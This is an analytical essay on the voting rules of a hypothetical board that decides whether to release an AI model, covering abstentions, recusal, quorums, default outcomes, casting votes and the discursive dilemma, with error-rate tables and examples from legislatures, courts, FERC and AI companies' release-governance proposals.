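Any rule that satisfies all three axioms is a quota rule whose threshold may vary with the number of votes cast. To identify the narrower classes, Terzopoulou strengthens weak monotonicity to *monotonicity*, which also covers members who would otherwise abstain: their voting yes can never make a proposal fail, and their voting no can never make one pass. Two further axioms then distinguish rules that require a fixed number of yes votes from rules that require a fixed lead of yes votes over no votes.

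*Independence* requires the result to depend only on who votes yes. Among rules that satisfy anonymity and monotonicity, exactly those that require a fixed number of yes votes satisfy it. A rule that requires yes votes to lead no votes by a fixed margin violates it. If one of the three opponents in the example abstains instead, the vote changes from four to three to four to two, and a board that requires a lead of two now releases the model, although no additional member supports release.

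*Cancellation* requires that the result stay the same if two abstaining members vote after all, one yes and one no. The only rules that satisfy cancellation, anonymity, monotonicity and weak independence are those that require yes votes to exceed no votes by a fixed number. A rule that requires a majority of all members violates cancellation. In the example, the two extra votes change four to three into five to four, and the fifth yes vote turns a no-go into a go even though the lead is still one. A rule that requires two thirds of votes cast also violates cancellation, because four to two passes and five to three fails.

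Cancellation seems the more important of the two for a board that judges whether a model is safe, because a yes and a no from equally competent members offset each other as evidence.

Monotonicity also protects a rule against dishonest voting. Terzopoulou proves that a quota rule is monotonic if and only if members with an opinion never gain by hiding or reversing it. Rules that require a fixed number of yes votes, a fixed lead of yes over no, or two thirds of votes cast are all monotonic, but adding a quorum can make a rule lose this property.

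Requiring a fixed number of yes votes can also leave the board without a decision. If five are required and four members vote for release, three vote against and two abstain, neither side has enough votes and the default outcome applies. Counting abstentions as no votes is therefore cautious only if the model stays unreleased by default.

A board can also set separate thresholds for a go and a no-go and leave the matter undecided if neither is met. Christoff and Grossi (2017), in *Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy*, define quota rules this way, with each threshold a share of the votes cast. If both thresholds are two thirds, the vote in the example ends without a decision. They prove that among rules with the same threshold for both answers, a simple majority leaves the fewest cases undecided.

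### Rules in use

The closest legal parallel to a release board may be the ethics board that approves research on human subjects in the United States. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a majority of the board's members must be present, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific, and a majority of those present must approve the study. UC San Diego's *Quorum* (2025), a training document for such boards, notes that the Food and Drug Administration's regulations contain the same rule. Because the required majority is based on the members present, abstaining has the same effect as voting no, but being absent does not.

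In the Council of the European Union, where the governments of the member states vote, the effect of an abstention depends on the kind of decision. Most decisions need a qualified majority, which is a set share of the states and of the EU's population, so abstentions count as no votes. Some decisions, such as those on taxation, require unanimity. Abstentions do not block these, so a government can let a measure pass without supporting it. Terzopoulou describes these abstentions as yes votes, as do Birkmeier and colleagues. A release board that copied the unanimity rule would weaken its safeguard, because one yes vote and eight abstentions would count as unanimity.

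On the United Nations Security Council, the effect of an abstention depends on who abstains. Most resolutions need nine yes votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members can veto them. In practice, a permanent member's abstention has not counted as a veto since 1946, according to *Voting Power in the UN Security Council* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2014), although the Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, which seems to imply that it should. If nine of the ten rotating members vote yes and all five permanent members abstain, the resolution passes. When a rotating member abstains, the effect is the same as voting no, because only yes votes count toward the nine.

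Members of Meta's Oversight Board may not abstain when they deliberate on a case, at least under the rules that Schuett and colleagues described in 2023, so a majority of members present is also a majority of votes cast. Abstention could still matter when a committee selects the board's cases. The committee aims for consensus but needs only a simple majority, according to the board's *Rulebook for Case Reviews and Policy Guidance* (2024).

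If a voting rule is vague about how to count abstentions, the problem may go unnoticed until a close vote. Vermeule describes a dispute over a clause in the Alabama constitution under which a bill needs "a majority of each house" recorded in its favour. One judge listed three possible readings. In the 105-member lower house, with the minimum of 53 members present, a bill might need 53 yes votes (a majority of all members), 27 (a majority of those present), or only more yes votes than no votes, such as ten to five.

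In the Philippine Senate in 2004, nine senators voted for a resolution, none voted against it, and nine abstained. Its supporters declared victory, but the Senate's president ruled that nine votes and nine abstentions made a tie, so the resolution failed. Vermeule notes that the president in effect changed the counting rule after the votes were in. A company's charter can avoid such a dispute by stating the condition for approving a release as a formula, or by giving an example that includes abstentions.

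### How abstentions shift voting power

The standard way to measure a member's voting power is to count how often that member is pivotal. Machover observes in *Response to Braham and Steffen* that, for a long time, almost everyone who studied voting power assumed that a member who does not vote yes votes no. They even misreported real rules, including those of the US Congress and the Security Council, as counting an abstention as a no. *Models and reality* (2002), by Dan Felsenthal and Machover, suggests that the theory had influenced how researchers read the rules. Felsenthal and Machover proposed *ternary voting games* instead, in which each member can vote yes, vote no or abstain.

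On the Security Council, it makes a large difference whether a permanent member's abstention counts as a veto. Felsenthal and Machover used the Banzhaf index, which gives each member's share of all the cases in which a change in one member's vote would change the outcome. If an abstention by a permanent member were a veto, each permanent member would have 16.7% of the voting power and each rotating member 1.7%. In practice, such an abstention is not a veto, so the shares are 10.4% and 4.8%, and the chance that a resolution passes rises from 2.6% to 4.0%.

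These figures depend on Felsenthal and Machover's assumption that permanent members are equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain. Machover concedes that one third seems unrealistically high for abstention. The chance of passing rises partly because each permanent member votes no half the time in the model without abstention, but only a third of the time in the model with it.

Suppose that each member of the board of nine who votes is equally likely to vote yes or no. If nobody abstains, each member's vote decides the outcome 27% of the time. If two of the other eight abstain, this rises to 31% under a majority of votes cast but falls to 23% under a majority of all members. With four abstentions, the figures are 38% and 6%. Under a majority of all members, abstentions reduce the influence of those who still vote, because approval becomes so unlikely that one vote rarely changes the outcome.

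Birkmeier and colleagues found the same pattern for the Bundesrat, the chamber in which Germany's sixteen states vote on federal laws. A state's coalition government often abstains when its parties disagree. Only yes votes count towards the required majority, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Wolfgang Schäuble, then interior minister, proposed requiring a majority of votes cast instead. Birkmeier and colleagues calculated that the chance of passing a law falls steeply as abstentions become more common under the existing rule, but would hardly change under Schäuble's.

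Under Schäuble's rule, more frequent abstention would make constitutional amendments, which need a two-thirds majority, slightly easier to pass. Birkmeier and colleagues doubt that this is a reasonable aim, and suggest that the chamber might exclude abstentions from ordinary votes but keep counting them as no votes on amendments. If a release board requires a supermajority because a mistaken approval could do serious harm, it has the same reason to be cautious about excluding abstentions.

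### Whether abstentions should count

The main argument for leaving abstentions out is that uninformed members should not distort the result. Suppose that seven members each judge a model correctly with probability 0.7 and the other two can only guess. If all nine vote and a simple majority decides, the board releases 15.8% of unsafe models and holds back 15.8% of safe ones. If the two abstain and the board counts only votes cast, both rates fall to 12.6%. If the board counts their abstentions as votes against release, five of the seven informed members must vote in favor. The board then releases only 2.9% of unsafe models but holds back 35.3% of safe ones.

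A board that wants that trade could make it openly by raising the threshold. When abstentions count as no votes, how strict the rule is depends on how many members happen to be undecided. The table shows how much the error rates can change if all nine members attend and those who vote have a competence of 0.7. Each cell gives the share of unsafe models that the board releases, then the share of safe models that it holds back.

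| Rule | No abstentions | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | 9.9% / 9.9% | 12.6% / 12.6% | 16.3% / 16.3% | 21.6% / 21.6% |
| Majority of members present, or of all nine | 9.9% / 9.9% | 2.9% / 35.3% | 0.2% / 83.2% | 0% / 100% |
| Abstention as consent | 9.9% / 9.9% | 35.3% / 2.9% | 83.2% / 0.2% | 100% / 0% |
| Two thirds of votes cast | 2.5% / 27.0% | 2.9% / 35.3% | 3.1% / 47.2% | 21.6% / 21.6% |
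| Lead of two | 2.5% / 27.0% | 2.9% / 35.3% | 3.1% / 47.2% | 2.7% / 65.7% |

A formal comparison of the two most common rules also favours leaving abstentions out of the count. *The Properties of Simple Vs. Absolute Majority Rule* (Dougherty and Edward, 2010) compares a majority of votes cast with a majority of all members on five criteria, such as the expected gain to the group. A majority of votes cast does better on four of the five under most conditions when members vote sincerely, but the two rules perform much more alike when members vote strategically. These criteria measure how well a decision serves the voters' own preferences. Most of the people a dangerous model would harm are not on the board, so the result applies only partly to release decisions.

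One objection to leaving abstentions out of the count is that a handful of people could release a model. Laruelle and Valenciano note that under a majority of votes cast, a single yes vote is enough if everyone else abstains or stays away. On the board of nine, that one member would release 30% of unsafe models. A quorum is the usual guard against this, but a quorum that counts members present doesn't prevent it if the other eight attend and abstain.

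Unlike Dougherty and Edward, Vermeule concludes that a majority of all members is the better rule under plausible conditions. One reason is that a minority can exploit absences when a majority of votes cast is enough. If three supporters and two opponents attend, the board releases the model, even if all four absent members would have voted no. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought this danger small, since the majority could reverse the decision the next day. Vermeule replies that some decisions cannot be reversed in practice, such as a measure that reveals information to the public. Publishing a model's weights is a decision of that kind. Bentham's point is stronger if the model runs only on the company's own servers, because the company can then withdraw it, although some harm may already have occurred.

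Vermeule compares requiring a majority of all members to buying insurance. The rule protects an absent majority from a surprise vote, and the premium is the risk that a widely supported proposal fails because too few members turn up. Under this rule, the board of nine releases the model if the vote is five to four, but not if it is four to none with five abstentions.

This is hard to defend if the votes are evidence about safety. At a competence of 0.7, a vote of four to none multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about 30, while a vote of five to four multiplies them by only 2.3. Requiring two thirds of votes cast has a similar fault. It accepts a vote of one to none, which also multiplies the odds by 2.3, but rejects a vote of five to three, which multiplies them by 5.4.

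A required lead avoids both faults because it depends only on the margin between yes and no votes, which an uninformed member's abstention does not change. In the earlier example with a 300-billion-dollar harm, the lead had to exceed 3.3 votes. The board would then release a model on a vote of six to two with one abstention, or four to none with five abstentions, but never with fewer than four yes votes. No parliament in Laruelle and Valenciano's survey requires a lead of more than one vote, so there is little experience of how members would behave if a larger lead were required.

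The argument for a lead also depends on abstentions carrying no information. Some members abstain because they mildly disapprove, so ignoring their abstentions discards evidence against release. Several abstentions may also mean that the test results are hard to interpret, in which case the members who did vote are probably less reliable than usual. If so, the board should require a larger lead when many members abstain.

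Abstention can also hide opposition. Bentham complained that a legislator who is afraid to offend a minister or a friend can stay away and keep a clean reputation. If a proposal needs a majority of all members, that legislator can defeat it without openly opposing it. Vermeule argues that this is sometimes useful because it protects members from pressure by narrow interests. A director who fears the chief executive could help to stop a release by abstaining, whereas if the release needed only a majority of votes cast, the same abstention would make it easier to approve. But outsiders cannot tell whether a director who abstained had doubts about the model or was only badly prepared.

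Banning abstention would remove the counting problem, but Bentham objected that forcing a doubtful person to answer "is to oblige him to tell a lie". Machover quotes Bentham's alternative, a third list for "neuter" votes beside the yes and no lists. Members would have to answer publicly for being undecided, and a long neuter list would show that the assembly was not yet ready to decide. A release board could easily adopt this by recording abstentions by name and postponing the decision if there are more than, say, three.

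### Recused members and the denominator

Recusal is a separate question because a recused member should not affect the result. Under a majority of votes cast, or a required lead, a recused member is not counted. Under a majority of members present, the member has to leave the room or the charter has to treat them as absent. Otherwise, a director with shares in a rival company could help to block a release by sitting in silence. If the board treats abstention as consent, a director who would profit from the release could help to pass it in the same way.

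If a go requires a majority of all members, the charter has to specify whether recused members count toward the total. Suppose two of nine members are recused. If the total stays at nine, a go needs five of the remaining seven votes. If it falls to seven, a go needs four. The error rates are those in the table for two abstentions. With equally competent members, requiring five votes gives 2.9% false gos and 35.3% false no-gos, and requiring four gives 12.6% of each.

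American appeals courts have had to choose between these readings. A case normally goes before three judges, and in most of these courts a majority of all active judges can order the full court to rehear it. In *Lewis v. University of Pittsburgh* (1983), which Vermeule describes, five of the eight available judges voted for a rehearing, but the request failed because the court had ten active judges. When Vermeule wrote in 2005, several other appeals courts left disqualified judges out of the count. Florida's supreme court chose to have the state's lower appeals courts use a majority of votes cast. It reasoned that otherwise, if two of eight judges were disqualified and one was ill, the other five would all have to agree.

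The UN Charter's rule is stricter. In certain decisions on peacefully settling a dispute, a country that is party to the dispute must abstain, but the resolution still needs nine yes votes.

Excluding disqualified members from the denominator gives more influence to whoever rules on conflicts of interest. On a board of nine, four members might favour a release and five oppose it. If the chair disqualifies two of the opponents, the release passes four to three. With a fixed denominator of nine, it would need five votes and fail. But a fixed denominator also lets a conflict of interest block a release that most of the other members support. If six members are in favour and three against, disqualifying two of the supporters leaves only four of the five votes needed.

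Members may also misreport their own conflicts of interest, a problem that Terzopoulou mentions but leaves to later research. A member with a settled opinion gains from hiding a conflict if recusal would take a vote away from their side. It therefore seems safer to have someone outside the board and the company's management rule on conflicts before members reveal how they intend to vote.

The federal appeals court in Boston left disqualified judges out of the count but required the remaining judges to be a majority of all active judges. Under that rule, a board of nine would need at least five members free of conflicts. A company that pays its directors in shares might fail this test if its charter treated those shares as a conflict, since every director would profit from a successful release. To avoid this, the charter would have to exempt ordinary director pay or name substitutes who hold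 no shares.

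## Quorums and what happens when no valid decision is reached

The Boston court's requirement that enough judges be free of conflicts is a kind of quorum. A quorum usually depends only on how many members take part, not on how they vote. It keeps a few members from deciding for everyone. Vermeule quotes Bentham's view that its main use is indirect, because business stalls when too few members come, and the people who run the assembly then work to bring in the rest. But a quorum can also give members who expect to lose a vote a reason to stay away, since their absence may prevent it.

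### Three requirements that go by the name of quorum

With $Y$, $N$ and $A$ again standing for yes votes, no votes and abstentions, a charter can require a minimum in three places:

- *Attendance quorum*: enough members must be present, $Y+N+A \geq a$.
- *Votes-cast quorum*: enough members must vote yes or no, $Y+N \geq v$.
- *Yes-vote minimum*: enough members must vote yes, $Y \geq m$.

Each type of quorum applies in addition to a majority rule such as $Y > N$. Parliaments most often use an attendance quorum, which can be very low. In the survey by Laruelle and Valenciano, the British House of Commons needs only 40 of its 650 members present. Germany and Hungary use a yes-vote minimum in referendums, where a quarter of the electorate must vote in favour. For ordinary motions, Turkey's parliament combined a majority of members present with an attendance quorum of one third and a yes-vote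 minimum of one quarter.

Unlike an attendance quorum, a votes-cast quorum or a yes-vote minimum prevents a release on one yes vote and eight abstentions.

Requiring yes votes from more than half the board is the same as requiring a majority of all members. A nine-member board that requires five yes votes therefore does not need a separate quorum of five, since it cannot approve anything with fewer than five members present. Adding an attendance quorum of six would do harm, because four opponents could then block a decision that the other five support by not attending.

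### How opponents can win by leaving

Suppose a board of nine needs six members present and decides by a majority of votes cast. Six attend, and they favour release by four to two. If everyone votes, the board approves the release. If one of the two opponents leaves before the vote, the board loses its quorum and the model stays unreleased. The table compares this attendance quorum with the two alternatives.

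| Requirement | Both opponents vote no | One opponent abstains | One opponent walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six members present | go | go | no quorum, so no-go |
| Six votes cast | go | no quorum, so no-go | no quorum, so no-go |
| Four yes votes | go | go | go |

A votes-cast quorum makes obstruction easier because opponents can block a decision by not voting, without leaving the room. The US House of Representatives had such a quorum until 1890, and minorities regularly blocked business by sitting in silence, a tactic known as the disappearing quorum. According to Vermeule, the famous first case came when John Quincy Adams and others refused to answer the roll call on a pro-slavery bill. Speaker Thomas Reed ended the practice by counting members who were present but silent. Laruelle and Valenciano leave this kind of quorum out of their analysis because under it an abstention can hurt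 a proposal more than a no vote.

Only the yes-vote minimum prevents the walk-out, but it has two drawbacks. It makes the board strict when attendance is low. If five members with a competence of 0.7 attend and four must vote yes, the board releases 3.1% of unsafe models but holds back 47.2% of safe ones. With a simple majority of the five, both error rates would be 16.3%. A yes-vote minimum can also reject a vote of three to none and accept one of four to three, as can a majority of all members.

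The other drawback is that four supporters can meet on their own. For 27% of unsafe models, at least four of the nine members will believe that the model is safe. If those members can hold a valid meeting without the rest, the share of unsafe models that the board approves rises from 9.9% to 27%. A charter can deal with this by making a vote valid only if every member was notified of the meeting and the proposal. Opponents who know about the vote have a strong reason to attend.

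An attendance quorum also raises the real threshold for a release. If $n$ members could attend and $a$ must, then $n-a+1$ of them can block any decision by staying away. On a full board of nine with a quorum of six, four members can do this, so a release needs six supporters even though the charter requires only a majority of votes cast. This lowers false gos from 9.9% to 2.5% and raises false no-gos from 9.9% to 27%. If three members are already absent for reasons unrelated to the vote, a single opponent can block the release by staying away. The remaining six would therefore have to be unanimous, and they would hold back 88% of safe models, compared with 26% under a majority vote.

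Laruelle and Valenciano prove that voting yes never hurts a supporter under any of the rules they study. Under most of them, voting no never hurts an opponent either, but it can when the rule combines an attendance quorum with a majority of votes cast or of members present. In the example above, an opponent did better by leaving than by voting no. But if eight members attend and split four to four, the release fails, and if one opponent then leaves, the remaining seven pass it four to three. An opponent therefore has to guess how many others will come and how they will vote.

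They also describe a *rejection quorum*, which blocks a proposal once a certain number of members vote against it. If four no votes block a release and all nine members vote, the board again needs six yes votes, so the error rates are the same as when four opponents can break the quorum. But with a rejection quorum, opponents have to attend and vote to block the release, and the other members can ask them why. A rejection quorum does not protect against low attendance, so a board would also have to require a minimum number of yes votes.

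Walk-outs to block a quorum do happen. In a dispute over electoral districts, 51 members of the Texas legislature's 150-seat lower chamber left, which put attendance one short of the quorum of 100. The majority party could not conduct business even though it held 88 seats. Vermeule notes that the political damage from such an obvious manoeuvre soon forced the members to return. Directors meet in private, so a walk-out might do less harm to their public reputation, though they would still have to face their colleagues.

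Breaking a quorum is sometimes legitimate. In the earlier example of a surprise vote, one of the two opponents could stop the vote by leaving if the quorum were five. But a quorum rule allows abusive walkouts as well as legitimate ones, so a board that wants to protect absent majorities would do better to require a majority of all members.

### Laboratory evidence

Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2015), in *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts*, tested two rules used in referendums. A *participation quorum* requires a minimum turnout, and an *approval quorum* requires a minimum number of yes votes. Both reduced turnout and made people who preferred the status quo far more likely to boycott the vote. The participation quorum discouraged voting more than the approval quorum did.

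*What are the best quorum rules?* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2019) reports a second experiment by the same researchers, with groups of nine, the size of the imaginary board. In Heidelberg, 216 students played 48 rounds in 24 fixed groups. In each round, the computer assigned every player to favour either a change or the status quo. Players knew their own side and the odds of being on each side, but not how many others were on their side. Each player then stated the most they would pay to vote, from 0 to 100 points. The computer drew a random cost in the same range, and the player voted if the cost was no higher than the stated amount. Every member of the winning side earned 425 points. Voting itself earned 25 points, to imitate a sense of civic duty.

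Each group played some rounds without a quorum and others with one of three rules: at least four people had to vote, at least three had to vote for change, or four votes for the status quo were enough to block the change. The turnout rule can give a supporter of the status quo a reason to abstain. If one other person votes for the status quo and two vote for change, turnout is three and the status quo survives. A second vote for the status quo would bring turnout to four and produce a tie, which the computer settled at random.

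The players seem to have understood this. When the odds favoured the status quo by two to one, its supporters voted 66% of the time without a quorum and 39% with the turnout rule. People who wanted change voted more often with the rule, 40% of the time instead of 31%. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues then used the average behaviour to calculate how often each side would win. The results below restate their calculations as the chance that the minority gets its way.

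| For change / for status quo | No quorum | Four must vote | Three must vote for change | Four votes against block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 6 | 11% | 16% | 7% | 4% |
| 4 / 5 | 34% | 39% | 30% | 19% |
| 5 / 4 | 34% | 38% | 38% | 52% |
| 6 / 3 | 11% | 22% | 15% | 20% |

The turnout rule made a wrong result more likely in every row. The approval quorum shifted the result towards the status quo by four percentage points in every row, and the rejection quorum shifted it by 7 to 18 points. If change stands for releasing a model, a board that fears wrongly releasing a model more than wrongly withholding one might well choose the approval or rejection quorum, but it has no reason to choose the turnout rule.

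Both the turnout rule and the approval quorum led to more outright boycotts in the first experiment, but only the turnout rule did in the second. The researchers attribute the difference to the reward for voting. Directors' situation is probably closer to the second experiment, since attending meetings is part of their job.

Theoretical work also mostly favours approval quorums. *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums* concludes that a minimum turnout can keep the status quo when change would be better, or bring change when the status quo would be better, and that an approval quorum avoids this. But Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko (2023), in *Approval vs. Participation Quorums*, find that the two rules often lead to identical behaviour when voting is burdensome. People who prefer the status quo may then stay at home under either rule, and where behaviour does differ, the effect on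 results is small. They still suggest that an approval quorum of close to half the voters, or no quorum, is often best.

These results apply only partly to a release board. The players could not talk, could not see who else was taking part and had to decide in advance. Directors can count heads and leave at the last minute, so a deliberate walk-out is easier for them than a boycott was for the students. But once directors are in the room, voting takes almost no effort, which removes the reason for abstaining that the model of Vorobyev and colleagues depends on. The players also had assigned interests, while directors are supposed to judge a question of fact, and one who doubts their own judgment may not want to obstruct the rest. The incentive to break an attendance quorum exists on any board, but how often directors would act on it is unknown, and the Heidelberg percentages are weak evidence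 of it.

### The default outcome

So far, the model has stayed unreleased when the board lacked a quorum. Suppose instead that the company announces it will release the model on Friday unless the board votes to stop it. Six members attend, of whom four want to stop the release and two want it to proceed. If one of the two walks out, the board loses its quorum and the company releases the model on Friday. When all nine members are available, any four who favour release can ensure it by staying away. Under this default, the board would release 27% of unsafe models and hold back 2.5% of safe ones, the reverse of the figures when the default is no-go.

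A quorum protects against a mistaken release only if the model stays unreleased when the board fails to reach a valid decision. Schuett and colleagues' warning about inaction also depends on what happens by default.

Boards also fail to decide for ordinary reasons, such as illness or a full calendar. If this happens with probability $d$, regardless of whether the model is safe, then

$$P(\text{false go}) = (1-d)\,f + d\,g$$

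where $f$ is the board's own rate of false gos and $g$ is the rate under the default. The table uses a simple majority of nine and assumes that one proposal in ten gets no valid decision.

| If the board reaches no decision | False go | False no-go |
|---|---|---|
| the model stays unreleased | 8.9% | 18.9% |
| the company releases the model | 18.9% | 8.9% |
| one person with a competence of 0.7 decides | 11.9% | 11.9% |

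These figures probably make a default of release look better than it is. A board is more likely to fail to reach a valid decision when a model's test results are disturbing or hard to interpret, and those models most need a decision.

**Electricity rates.** The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale electricity prices in the United States. A utility that wants to change its rates gives 60 days' notice, and the change takes effect by default unless the Commission acts. As Judge Roth explains in an opinion for a federal appeals court, the Commission has five seats, needs three members for a quorum and decides by a majority of those present. With one seat empty, it can split two to two.

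In 2016 another appeals court ruled that nobody could challenge the result of such a split in court, because the Commission had not issued an order. Congress amended the law in 2018. If the commissioners now split two to two or lack a quorum, their failure to act counts as an order accepting the proposed change, and each commissioner has to explain their view in writing. The courts can then review those reasons.

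The default has had large effects. In 2019 the Commission voted two to one for a rule that raised the bids of state-subsidised power plants in auctions run by PJM, a grid operator serving about fifty million people. In 2021 PJM filed a narrower replacement, which took effect without a decision by the Commission. Roth's court let it stand. In another case, the judge Wilkins (2023) recounts that a new electricity market in the south-eastern states also began after a two-to-two deadlock.

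This default suits a system in which utilities set their own rates and the regulator only checks them, but it would be a poor model for dangerous AI systems. If only three commissioners were in office and two opposed a filing, the third could apparently let it take effect by staying away until the 60 days ran out. The duty to give written reasons is still worth copying, whatever the default, because it would leave a record of why a release board failed to decide.

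OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed that the most capable models undergo evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Under this proposal, CAISI could not block a release even if it finished on time. It would recommend safeguards, and the developer would decide and publish its response. The deadline would let a developer release a model before anyone outside the company knows the results. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, observes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to keep up with them. It contrasts this with a proposal Anthropic published eight days later, which would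 let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

There is a fair argument for some deadline, because without one an understaffed agency could hold back a safe model indefinitely without ever finding anything wrong with it. But OpenAI also wants the requirement to begin only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, which weakens the case for allowing release when an evaluation is late. As the proposal stands, a developer with a worrying model would gain from a slow evaluation. An extension, or a release limited to a few customers until the results arrive, would protect the developer from endless delay at less risk.

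OpenAI's leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, so the Preparedness Framework states that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by prolonging debate. If the group splits, fails to meet or asks for more time, the decision passes to the chief executive or a designee.

Here the chief executive decides by default, as in the last row of the table. Members of the group therefore gain nothing by staying away. The chief executive can stop a release as well as approve one without waiting for the group's advice. The risk is that the chief executive may be under commercial pressure. If that led them to approve half of all unsafe models, false gos in the table would rise from 11.9% to 13.9%, and much further if the group often failed to advise in time. A milder rule would let the leadership act alone to stop or delay a release, but require the group's advice before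 approving one.

### Ties and casting votes

A board of nine can tie as soon as one member is missing. If eight members with a competence of 0.7 vote, they split four to four 13.6% of the time, whether the model is safe or not. Vermeule notes that in most legislatures a tie defeats the proposal, so the effect of a tie depends on how the proposal is worded. Under that rule, a tie on a motion to release the model prevents its release, while a tie on a motion to withdraw a model that is already public leaves it public.

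Many organisations give the chair a *casting vote* to break ties. The chair may vote only when the others are tied, or may vote like everyone else and then vote again if there is a tie.

| How the board settles a four-to-four tie | False go | False no-go |
|---|---|---|
| A tie means no-go | 5.8% | 19.4% |
| A tie means go | 19.4% | 5.8% |
| The chair, one of the eight, votes a second time | 12.6% | 12.6% |
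| The chair, a ninth member, votes only to break the tie | 9.9% | 9.9% |

A chair who votes only to break ties has the same influence as an ordinary ninth member, because a ninth vote matters only when the other eight are tied. If the chair is instead one of the eight and breaks ties with a second vote, that vote adds no information, because the board already knows the chair's view, and the board's error rates are the same as those of a board of seven. Votes for and against from equally competent members cancel out, so a tied board should do whatever it would have done without a vote. For a model that might cause severe harm, that usually means not releasing it.

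Giving the chair a second, casting vote also concentrates power in one person. If the chief executive chairs the board, they and three other directors can tie with four who oppose a release, and the chief executive can then break the tie in favour of it. The charter should also state whether a casting vote counts towards a yes-vote minimum. Otherwise, if the minimum is five, it is unclear whether four yes votes and a casting vote are enough.

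### Vacancies and urgent decisions

When a board has vacant seats, it matters whether the quorum is a share of all seats or only of the members in office. If a nine-seat board has three vacancies, a quorum of two thirds of all seats requires all six remaining members to attend, so any one of them can prevent a decision by staying away. A quorum of two thirds of the members in office would be four, which avoids the deadlock but lets a shrinking board keep making decisions meant for nine people.

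If the company appoints the board's members, the default outcome also affects how quickly it fills empty seats. A company that cannot release a model without a quorum has a reason to find replacements soon. If models go out whenever the board lacks a quorum, the company could disable its own safeguard by leaving four of the nine seats empty. Requiring a fixed minimum of yes votes, with a default of no-go, removes that incentive.

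Withdrawing a model can be very urgent, whereas releasing one rarely is. OpenAI has a fast track for rapidly developing risks of severe harm, in which the Safety Advisory Group handles the report urgently while its chair works with the company's leadership on an immediate response. If a board must decide on withdrawal itself, a high quorum is most dangerous in these cases, because the model stays in use while members try to find a time to meet.

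Requiring fewer votes to suspend a model than to release it would help. If four of nine votes are enough, the board suspends 97.5% of unsafe models and 27% of safe ones, compared with 90.1% and 9.9% under a simple majority. This trade-off is reasonable if a suspension is short and the company can reverse it. But a suspension that lapses after a week unless the full board confirms it would bring back the earlier problem, because members who want the model back in use could stay away from the second meeting. It is safer for the suspension to last until five members vote to lift it, because neither side can defeat that requirement by staying away.

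## Voting on the reasons or on the release

So far the board has voted on a single question, whether to release the model. It could instead vote on the premises and let the answers determine the decision. The two methods can give opposite results even if every member reasons correctly.

### A puzzle from the courts

Legal scholars noticed the problem early because courts have to justify their verdicts. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) traces modern interest in it to two papers by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager on courts with several judges. In an example of the kind they studied, three judges hear a claim for breach of contract. The plaintiff should win only if there was a contract and the defendant broke it.

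| | Was there a contract? | Did the defendant's conduct amount to a breach? | Should the plaintiff win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The second judge thinks that there was no contract, but that the defendant would have broken it if there had been one. None of the judges has made a logical mistake, yet the plaintiff wins if the court votes on the two issues and the defendant wins if it votes on the verdict.

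Kornhauser and Sager called this the doctrinal paradox because legal doctrine links the issues to the verdict. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that any group that tries to base its decisions on reasons can face the problem, and gave it the broader name *discursive dilemma*.

A release board has the same two options as the court. Under the *premise-based procedure*, the board decides each premise by majority vote, and the release decision follows logically from the results. Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, each member weighs the premises privately and the board votes only on release.

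### Two mirror cases

Suppose first that a release requires two claims to be true: A, "the model stays within its authorised scope", and B, "the model reports its actions truthfully". Three of the nine members accept both, three accept only A and three accept only B.

Now suppose that either of two premises is enough to justify release. Premise A might be that the model cannot help an amateur make a known weapon, and premise B that the safeguards would stop an amateur from getting that help. Three members accept only A, three accept only B, and three accept neither.

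| | Accept A | Accept B | Premise-based procedure | Favour release | Conclusion-based procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises needed | 6 | 6 | go | 3 | no-go |
| Either premise enough | 3 | 3 | no-go | 6 | go |

In the first case, six members think the model has a serious fault but disagree about which one. In the second, six members think it is safe to release, but no single reason has majority support.

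Whether this matters depends on how far a group has to agree on its reasons. List contrasts two views in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*. The first is that people only need to agree on what to do. Legislators can all vote to protect a forest, some for its beauty and others for its medicinal plants, and a vote on the official reason would only divide them. The second is that a group owes the public a justification, and should decide on its reasons as carefully as on its actions.

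A company that releases a dangerous technology seems closer to the second position. OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployment decisions. If its advisers voted as in the second mirror case, it could not truthfully say either that they had found the model harmless or that they had found the safeguards sufficient. But voting on the premises in the first case would let the company publish a complete set of reasons for a release that six of nine members oppose.

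### Which procedure is stricter

Conflicts between the two procedures follow a pattern. Suppose a decision depends on $k$ premises, every member answers yes or no to each, and each member's view on release follows from those answers. Let $S_i$ be the set of members who accept premise $i$.

If the release needs every premise, the members who favour it are those who belong to all of these sets. They can't outnumber the members of any one set, so

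$$|S_1\cap\dots\cap S_k|>\frac{n}{2}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad |S_i|>\frac{n}{2}\ \text{ for every } i$$

Whenever the conclusion-based procedure gives a go, the premise-based procedure therefore gives one too. It is never the stricter of the two.

If any one premise is enough, the members who favour release are those who belong to at least one of the sets. They are at least as numerous as the members of any single set, so

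$$|S_i|>\frac{n}{2}\ \text{ for some } i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad |S_1\cup\dots\cup S_k|>\frac{n}{2}$$

Here, any release approved under the premise-based procedure would also be approved under the conclusion-based procedure, so voting on premises is never more lenient. List (2001), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, reaches both results for two premises by comparing when each procedure decides correctly. The argument also works for a supermajority if the board uses the same threshold for every question. It can fail if members abstain on some questions and answer others.

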